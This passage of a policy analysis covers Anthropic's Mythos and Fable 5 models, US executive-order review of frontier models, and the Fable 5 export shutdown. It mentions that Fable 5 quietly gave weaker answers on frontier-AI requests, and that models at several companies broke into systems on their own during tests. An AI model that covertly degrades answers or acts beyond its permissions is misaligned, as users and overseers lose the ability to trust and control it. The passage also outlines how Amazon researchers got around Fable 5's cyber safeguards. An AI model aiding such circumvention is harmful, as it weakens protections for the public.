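Carlini and colleagues compare Mythos to fuzzers, programs that feed random data to software until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security experts had feared, but they helped defenders more in the long run, and defenders now use them routinely. Anthropic expected AI models to follow the same course, so the head start had to last only until defenders caught up.

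For companies that could repair their own code, the plan worked well. The Firefox team fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had fixed two releases earlier with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems. Together, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks.

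Open-source software was different because much of it depends on volunteers. Anthropic had used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and published the results on May 22 in a progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. The table shows what happened to those 6,202.

| Stage reached by May 22, 2026 | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
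|---|---|
| Mythos Preview flagged | 6,202 |
| Security experts had checked | 1,752 |
| Experts confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Experts confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

The 530 include reports that Anthropic sent unchecked because some maintainers had asked for them that way. Coopersmith (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, that the company's public dashboard showed 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 patches, counting flaws of every severity.

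Anthropic gave three explanations for the small number of patches. Most of the reports were recent, and maintainers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. The count also missed some repairs that maintainers had made without announcing them. But the company conceded that the low number also reflected a real problem, since maintainers were already struggling with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos.

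These figures suggest that the maintainers lacked people to make repairs, not a stronger model. In three weeks, business customers using Anthropic's weaker public model, Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code, over 20 times the open-source total. Those flaws were probably easier on average, but the larger difference was that the customers had staff who could change the code. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, also concludes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that people who can sort and repair flaws are the scarce resource.

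How long the head start must last depends on how quickly maintainers can fix the flaws. Based on the share that experts had confirmed, Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of the open-source flaws it had already found to prove serious. If maintainers made all 75 patches in the six weeks after launch, fixing the rest at that pace would take more than six years. They will surely work faster, since many reports had barely arrived. Even for a single flaw, Anthropic's disclosure policy allows up to 90 days for a patch and another 45 for users to install it, so a flaw reported on April 7 could stay secret until August 20.

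A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so users remain exposed until they install it. Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If defenders' head start ends when the patches come out, it ends too early for anyone who installs updates late.

Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. That is enough time for a large company to repair its most important software, but far too little to clear the whole backlog. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right, but warns that restricting access can draw money and attention away from repairs. It notes that the Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the federal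 cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. A head start will do little good unless officials also fund the patching.

### The White House objects to a longer list

In late April Anthropic wanted to give roughly 70 more organizations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to about 120. The Wall Street Journal reported on April 29 that the White House opposed the plan, and an unnamed administration official confirmed this to Bloomberg that night. Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* reports that the administration had security concerns, and that officials worried Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without slowing use by the government, including the NSA. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, President Trump's adviser David Sacks was among those who believed Anthropic had less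 computing capacity than its competitors.

Anthropic rejected the second reason, a shortage of compute. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding that the company was discussing with the government how to bring more parties in. If that was true, only the security reason remained, and officials never explained it in public. The forum break-in gave them some grounds for concern, since access could leak through any new member. But defenders outside the list also remained exposed for longer, and nobody published an estimate of which risk was larger.

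The episode was awkward for the administration. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, after the two failed to agree on military use of Anthropic's models. The Pentagon and Anthropic were still fighting in court while other agencies tested Mythos and the White House tried to protect those agencies' access to it.

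Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the objection "the very first case that we know of" in which the US government restricted a new model's rollout on policy grounds, in a remark quoted on the blog of the software company MindStudio. Anthropic had already chosen to exclude the general public, so the objection did not reduce what ordinary people could use. It affected the organizations that Anthropic wanted to admit, which now faced a limit set partly by the government, with no published order or legal basis that they could challenge.

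On June 2, less than five weeks after the White House objected, Anthropic announced 150 new partners, about twice as many as the White House had opposed. Anthropic said it had first collaborated closely with the government and others for several weeks. Neither side explained what had changed. The objection may have delayed repairs at those organizations by a month, or Anthropic may have needed the month anyway to check their security.

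### Fable 5: the same model with some subjects blocked

In its June 2 announcement, Anthropic also wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, saying that its safeguards were now robust enough. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners received that day, but different filters around it. The public release came nine weeks after Glasswing began, before the 90-day window had closed even for flaws reported at launch, so from then on protection depended mostly on those filters.

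Anthropic's filters are separate AI systems, which it calls classifiers, that watch for dangerous requests. When one of them flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. Users can also choose to have the request blocked outright. At launch Anthropic listed three subjects:

- **Cybersecurity:** the filters cover writing exploits and the other steps of an attack, such as moving through a network after breaking in.
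- **Biology and chemistry:** Fable 5 handed over most requests on these subjects, including harmless ones. Anthropic had found that Mythos-class models could predict how genetic changes affect a virus's outer shell, which helps in designing gene therapies but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.
- **Distillation:** this means using one model's answers to train another. Anthropic wanted to stop competitors in authoritarian countries from copying Fable 5's abilities and releasing them without safeguards.

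Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that would work broadly, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute did make progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time. Three days after the launch, the government ordered foreign users cut off in response to a jailbreak that the company described as narrow.

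When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a fuller account of its cybersecurity filters. The filters should always block ransomware and sabotage. They also block penetration testing, in which experts break into a client's systems with permission, because the filters cannot verify the permission. Some less risky work gets through, and secure coding and debugging should pass. But Anthropic deliberately set the filters to stop many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, a zone it calls the safety margin. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

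Users ran into that margin at once. Matt Suiche, a cybersecurity veteran, complained in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that he got the weaker model just for asking for secure code. A reporter's basic questions about cancer also went to the old model, according to *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026). Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

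Anthropic responded that the filters triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That average means little to a biologist, because most of a biologist's questions were blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that holding the whole model back until the filters improved would have delayed access for everyone by weeks or months. On August 7 the company narrowed the biology filter, which cut the number of biology requests going to an older model by about 85 percent. People could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results, but the filter still blocked questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remained unusable for professional drug research.

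A fourth limit caused more anger because users could not see it. Critics found one paragraph in a 319-page safety document explaining that Fable 5 would quietly give weaker answers to requests about building frontier AI models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. The company argued that the measure avoided helping those most willing to break its terms. A hidden limit is harder to evade, but it also leaves honest users unable to tell whether a disappointing answer was deliberately weakened. After a day of protest, Anthropic apologized and made the limit visible.

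### Maker, regulator and appeals court

The quick reversal did not settle who should make such decisions. Anthropic had built the model, written the rules for using it and chosen who was exempt from them. A customer who thought a filter was wrong could complain or apply for special access, but Anthropic would decide that too. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out in Goldman's article that the company still let itself use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering others.

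Anthropic could reply that somebody had to decide and that no public body had the job. The Glasswing launch announcement suggested that an independent organization might eventually take over the larger projects. In early June, before the clash over Fable 5, chief executive Dario Amodei also called for mandatory testing and audits of frontier models. These statements answer the charge that the company wanted to regulate itself, but they did not help researchers whose requests were blocked that June.

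Other critics suspected that the warnings were advertising. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and found the low number of patches suspicious. The timing also fed these doubts, because Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before it launched Fable 5. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathized with the cynics but found Fable 5 very impressive.

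The suspicion is reasonable about the publicity but weaker about the model, because the British government's tests and Mozilla's 271 repairs did not depend on Anthropic's word. For flaws it could not yet describe, the company published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let outsiders check later that it had not made them up. It also had a plausible explanation for the patch count. Schneier's complaint that Anthropic would not release the details is harder to dismiss. Attackers could use details of unpatched flaws, so outsiders had to wait for most of the evidence.

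A government that took over the decision would not necessarily be easier to question. Krikorian, who wanted outside oversight of AI models, objected that the June order included no way to contest it.

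## Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished review framework

The government took on a share of these decisions on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order has fewer than 1,200 words, and section 3, which covers new models, does not mention the general public. The order affects ordinary people through the stages a model passes before it reaches them, but it leaves many of those stages undefined.

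### Ninety days, thirty or fourteen

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version in May, and the White House had invited technology executives to the Oval Office, but it canceled the event a few hours beforehand. Tillipman's Lawfare article *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) attributes the reversal to reported phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. Trump explained that he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

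The draft also had critics outside the industry. The blogger thezvi noted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* that Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warnings about AI catastrophe, both thought the planned system was probably worse than nothing. Trump signed anyway, twelve days after the cancellation. The signed order gives the government "up to" 30 days with a new model, down from 90 in the draft. Some in the industry had wanted 14.

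The length of the review matters because companies already hold new models back for a while before releasing them. If unreleased models are about two months ahead of public ones, as the America First Policy Institute estimated, a 90-day review would have lasted longer than that gap. A 30-day review fits within it if officials test the model while the company's own staff are still testing it, and a 14-day review would fit easily. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, Sacks called the cut "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases.

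In the text printed in the Federal Register, the 30-day review period runs up to the day the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". Some news reports, including The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, describe it as running up to public release. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, from the law firm Fenwick, points out that the public typically gets a model after the partners do, so the public's wait can exceed 30 days.

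Sacks also said that he and the White House had agreed to cover only models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and to leave out incremental new versions. Three weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, whose version number looks incremental. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

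### The classified test and the disclaimer

Section 3(a) gives several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models meet it, after consulting the national cyber director (a White House adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone design a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside the order.

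The test questions are kept secret for a good reason, since a developer who had seen them could train a model to get whatever score the developer wanted. Tillipman accepts this but objects that the standard is secret too, so a developer cannot tell what kind of ability brings a model under review. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) makes the same objection by comparing the framework with the old export rules for encryption. Those rules published a key length, so a company could work out whether it needed a license even though the government kept its assessment methods secret. De Mooy wants "the bit-length equivalent for AI".

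The threshold usually proposed is the amount of computing used to train a model. An earlier federal threshold was 10^26 operations, and the European Union uses 10^25. De Mooy concedes that this is a poor measure of danger. A company can arrange its training to stay just under the line, better methods can produce more capable models with the same computing, and a little extra training afterwards can make a model much more capable without crossing the line. She would therefore use a public threshold only to tell developers to expect a review, and then test what the model can do.

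The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different problem: the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models by it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in research centers that the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The paper acknowledges that another assessor would take time, and the public would wait longer for access unless the work fitted inside the 30 days.

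Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), developers "would be able to" ask whether a model meets the threshold, give the government access to it, and work with the government to select the trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

That disclaimer prevents officials from citing section 3 as the source of a licensing power, but it does not take away powers they hold under other laws. Section 5(a) expressly preserves those powers, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later. Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so neither a developer who objects to a decision nor a customer waiting for the model has a remedy under the order.

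### One imagined model

Suppose a developer finishes a hosted model called Larch on March 1 and chooses to take part in the review.

1. On March 1 the developer asks whether Larch meets the threshold. The order sets no deadline for an answer, so suppose it takes three weeks. Staying away would not necessarily have avoided the question, because, as Tillipman notes, nothing in the order makes the director's decision depend on a request from the developer.
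2. On March 22 the director decides that Larch is a covered frontier model. The developer may learn little about the reasons, since officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". Had Larch fallen short, the order would have asked nothing more and the developer could have released it to everyone the next day.
3. Government testers then have Larch for up to 30 days, until April 21. The order doesn't explain what happens if they find something alarming on day 29. They have no power under section 3 to forbid a release, but they can ask for more time. De Mooy wants the framework to allow release automatically when the time runs out, unless the government names a law that lets it restrict the model and gives its reasons.
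4. On April 21 the first trusted partners get access. The order contains no criteria for choosing them, no minimum number, and no way to settle a disagreement. If the developer proposes 200 organizations and officials accept 50, the other 150 wait with the public.
5. The partners have Larch to themselves for as long as the developer and the government see fit. Nine weeks passed between the start of Project Glasswing and the release of Claude Fable 5. A partner phase of the same length would end on June 23.
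6. The public gets Larch on June 23, or gets a version of it. Section 3 has no rules about filters, so any limit on hacking or biology questions would come from the developer or from informal pressure. The Commerce Department could still send the developer an is-informed letter the following week.

In this example the public waits 114 days. The 30-day review, the only stage with a time limit, takes up about a quarter of that time. The developer would have spent some of the wait on safety tests anyway, and that part is not a ceiling on public access. But an outsider could not tell from the calendar which days those were.

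The order also tests only one model at a time. De Mooy considers this a blind spot, because companies increasingly combine models into systems that share information and use outside tools. A model just below the threshold might do better with good tools and a second model checking its work, but the order does not provide for testing the combination.

### Gold Eagle and the choice of partners

Section 2(d) of the order set up a cybersecurity clearinghouse under the Treasury Department. It coordinates the search for software flaws so that teams do not interfere with one another, confirms that the flaws are real, and helps prioritize patches. Volunteer maintainers had fallen far behind on the reports from Mythos, so this was probably the part of the order that defenders needed most. The Congressional Research Service found, however, that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for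 it for 2027.

The administration launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle in mid-July, about two weeks after the order's deadline. That same week, a source told CNBC that it would do much more than coordinate repairs. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reported that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving which companies could use new models, and that the government would have to explicitly approve each early partner for future releases. The report left the future of Glasswing and OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak, in doubt.

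Section 2(d) does not give the clearinghouse that role. The closest provision is the clause in section 3(b) about selecting trusted partners together, but "collaborate" is a weaker word than "approve". The White House official who denied the story told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". That may be accurate about a model's general release while leaving out the choice of early partners. It is harder to reconcile with a June memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer". Gold's report relays the memo from The Information. Altman had little reason to invent this for his own employees, so officials were probably choosing customers in at least that case, whatever they planned for later ones.

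By early August roughly 100 organizations had early access, according to De Mooy, and the government had published no criteria for joining them. De Mooy calls this an industrial policy without accountability, because a researcher or small firm has no standing to ask for a place. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership in September as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on what an organization does. A company that maintains software for hundreds of hospitals could then cite that work in its application and would not need a contact in the White House.

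### What is known of the August framework

A White House official said the administration had finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. The administration has not published the contents, although the document is apparently not classified. The official said the government does not have to publish something merely because it is unclassified, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian summary of Axios reporting.

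Accounts differ on who had seen the framework. Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. But on August 4, people familiar with the plans told Semafor that those three companies and Meta had yet to see the details (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Both accounts could be right if the draft changed after the companies commented. Officials briefed companies at the White House that day, and Nvidia and Microsoft reportedly attended as well. A month later, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open models had largely missed the preview. A company that missed it would have to decide whether to join the process without having read its terms.

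Reports of the framework's contents come from people who attended or heard about the briefing. The Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) describes a review that covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, as measured by benchmarks. The review would probably cover the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but might not cover those from Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Ramkumar's sources thought companies and officials could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently, so the description of the secret threshold seems rather loose.

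Open-weight models, including Chinese ones, are exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The practical argument for this is that a Chinese company would be unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA, and reviewing only American open models would put their developers at a disadvantage. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at a conference that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI.

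The exemption is backwards on security grounds, though, because open-weight models are the ones officials cannot restrict after release. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, objected in The Standard that a voluntary process for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. Any delay would also fall mainly on the people who use those companies' products.

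The public has in some ways learned less about government testing since the order than it did before. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, had reported completing more than 40 assessments by May. A week after the signing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its findings while agencies carried out the order. Testing continued internally. CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that it happened. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Altman mentioned it, calling the process "productive".

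In mid-October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters because the UK's AI Security Institute published its own tests of Mythos Preview, which outsiders could compare with Anthropic's account. If the framework restricted that kind of sharing, the public would lose one of the few independent checks on such accounts.

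De Mooy also asks that each review end in one of a few fixed outcomes, from release to restriction, with written reasons and a right of appeal to another authority. De Mooy wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Meeting these requests would not reveal any test questions. In September the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, and a coalition from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework.

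Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, offers a more relaxed reading. It argues that the government has no rigorous standard to hide because nobody has one yet. It says private companies know far more about AI safety than officials do, and the real use of the review is to let the government see what is coming, for its own hacking as well as its defenses. A government would naturally keep that private. This reading is plausible and fits an order that tests only hacking. But it would weaken the case for holding back public access or choosing a company's customers, because officials could get their early look while the company finished its tests, without delaying the release.

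### How a voluntary review can bind

According to Ramkumar, makers of the strongest closed models "would have to voluntarily submit" them for testing. The phrase describes the companies' position fairly well, although "have to" and "voluntarily" seem contradictory.

De Mooy points out that an executive order cannot impose new legal duties unless Congress has already granted the power. The government cannot make a company hand over a model for this review without using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry. Yet executives have said skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone later raised a safety concern about the model, as happened with Claude Fable 5. Brad Carson, who heads Public First, a political group that favors AI safety rules, told CNN that the government may recall a dangerous product but had done so in an "ad hoc,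 personalized, opaque, possibly lawless" way.

Government purchasing is a slower form of pressure. Tillipman, who writes about procurement, explains how it would work. An agency buying an AI system could give a better rating to a vendor whose model has been through the review. Agency staff usually can't test a frontier model themselves, and nobody wants to have chosen a model that later causes a disaster, so they have good reason to rely on the NSA's work. In time the advantage would become a minimum requirement. Contractors would then demand the same from their own suppliers, so the requirement would reach even model developers that had never signed a federal contract.

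Federal rules have spread like this before. The government's security program for cloud services, FedRAMP, began as guidance to agencies, became a practical requirement for selling to them, and was later written into law. Accessibility rules for federal computer purchases changed ordinary commercial products because vendors found it cheaper to build one version than two. If AI companies did the same, terms they accepted to sell to the Pentagon could also affect ordinary users.

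So far this is mostly a forecast. Tillipman wrote in June, before the framework existed, and her examples come from other kinds of technology. She names no contract that requires the review. The companies also had their own reasons to go along. Altman said the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step. Companies that joined early could help write the terms, and Tillipman observes that accepting a voluntary system is the best argument against a mandatory one.

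Others worry that the review is not binding. The Congressional Research Service warned that it could miss models if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if reviewers had too little time to find the risks. A company could decide that its new model falls just short of state-of-the-art, skip the review, and release the model without having to tell anyone. Cairncross does not want to close that gap with regulation, which he said would "strangle growth" and be obsolete within 48 hours of the end of the rulemaking process.

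The right description depends on the company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the models that the framework most clearly covers, and they want federal business, so refusing would be expensive for them. A developer with a slightly weaker model, or one that publishes its weights, can ignore the framework. The ceiling therefore mostly affects customers of the three companies with the strongest hosted models.

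### The White House Accord

By September some of the companies were asking for stricter rules than the administration wanted to write. On September 29 Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary statement on how companies should control their own models. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee this work.

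The Accord covers more dangers than the June order does. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems on their own, which had happened during tests at several signatory companies. But the Accord leaves the checking to the companies and the auditors they hire. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that it does not name a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. It also sets no level of ability above which a company must keep a model from the public, and requires no waiting period before release.

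Trump called the Accord morally binding. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a significant positive step". Senator Elizabeth Warren called it "a recipe for disaster", according to AI Central's commentary *Incumbent Advantage*. The commentary says the document has 308 words and no deadlines or penalties, and objects that the leading companies already had most of these controls. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a passage saying "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If that happened, smaller developers would have to build from scratch the controls the signatories already had when they signed.

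Some deadlines came later, when the administration's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX representing Musk's side. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by December 31, 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By January 31, 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

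None of these steps sets a threshold for public release. An auditor's bad report might lead a board to delay a model's release, but that would be the company's own decision unless officials had pressed for it. The June order's threshold remains classified. Conner found that the framework was still unpublished on October 13, and Reuters' account of the task force's meeting does not mention its publication or any change to it.

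## The 19-day shutdown of Claude Fable 5

Seven weeks before its review framework was due, the government showed that it could take a finished model away from the public. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, one week after Trump signed the executive order. On June 12, a Commerce Department export order led the company to switch the model off for every customer. Ordinary users got it back on July 1.

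### June 9 to June 12

People on Anthropic's side say the launch did not surprise officials. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had notified officials several times and they did not object. Another told Reuters that the government had helped test the model and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials remember setting stricter expectations. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites sources who said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order.

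The shutdown followed a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also runs its models for cloud customers. Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the company called administration officials about it on the night of Thursday, June 11. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials, and that Trump approved the decision to restrict access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

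The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of that Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version reserved for vetted partners. The callers cited a "national security threat" but gave no details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

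Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited rules meant to keep technology from foreign military intelligence services but did not explain why these two models needed restricting, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

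### An order about foreigners, a shutdown for everyone

The letter left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people and could not verify their nationality in real time. A passport check would not have been enough, because the export rules treat lawful US residents like citizens, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The order took effect immediately, and every foreign user the company missed could have been a violation. The only safe way to comply that evening was to switch the models off for everyone.

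Restricting access by nationality was an odd response if the worry was a jailbreak, since an American criminal can use one as easily as a foreign spy. Officials probably chose it because they had export controls available, and those controls apply to what foreigners receive. A few hours earlier, they had also asked for both models to be taken down entirely. The order formally required less than that but led to the full shutdown, whether or not officials planned it.

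The shutdown stopped developers' automated work partway through, and companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon*. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos said that few customers had had time to build anything critical on Fable 5. He thought that if the government had pulled the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead, company systems would have failed around the world, because most firms have no tested backup model.

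Members of Project Glasswing also lost access to Mythos 5 in the shutdown, and Anthropic's foreign employees lost permission to use the models.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the researchers' paper because Anthropic had privately asked for her opinion, and she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems but repaired the code when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work that any good coding model has to be able to do.

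Officials saw something more dangerous. Fox Business, relying largely on administration sources, reported that the workaround unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos, Anthropic's more advanced model. Stamos disputed that in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), saying the White House seemed to be alarmed by a "proof of concept", a short piece of code showing that a flaw is real. Attackers can build on such code, and defenders use it to understand what they must fix. Mythos could search a huge program for hours and combine its findings into a complete attack, but Amazon did not claim to have made Fable 5 do that.

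On June 12 Anthropic described the findings as a small number of minor flaws that were already known. Its fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had by then run the same tests on other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight other models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. A foreign intelligence service that wanted this kind of help could therefore already have got it from another model.

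These tests show that other models could match the results in Amazon's report, but they don't show what a skilled attacker might have got out of Fable 5 after a month with the same technique. Anthropic says the technique reached only into its filters' safety margin. It also reported that the Commerce Department's own testers at CAISI had examined both the original safeguards, which had led to the order, and the improved ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

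Stamos organized an open letter asking Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to reverse the order. The letter had more than 40 signatures by Sunday evening and nearly 150 by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories included Moussouris, the internet pioneer Paul Vixie and the chief executive of the security company Sophos. They argued that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". They also wanted future enforcement to give companies time to fix problems and go no further than safety required, according to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (2026).

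The signatories knew what models on sale could do, so their judgment on that point carries weight. But Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the Amazon report, and many of them worked for companies that wanted these models. Moussouris is harder to dismiss as a partisan of Anthropic because she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department and had told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

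### The Commerce Department's explanation

In mid-July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, Kessler replied that assessment was CAISI's job. He said other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He also refused to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House.

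Lutnick's letter came less than a day after Amazon's call, which left little time for an independent evaluation. Officials could draw on earlier tests, but they had let the launch go ahead after those tests. Most likely, Amazon's report changed their minds and they checked what they could in the hours available.

On June 18, four House members, two from each party, had already asked for the evidence. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether the department had judged them all by one standard, and when officials had first raised a concern with Anthropic. An answer to the last question could settle the dispute about Friday morning.

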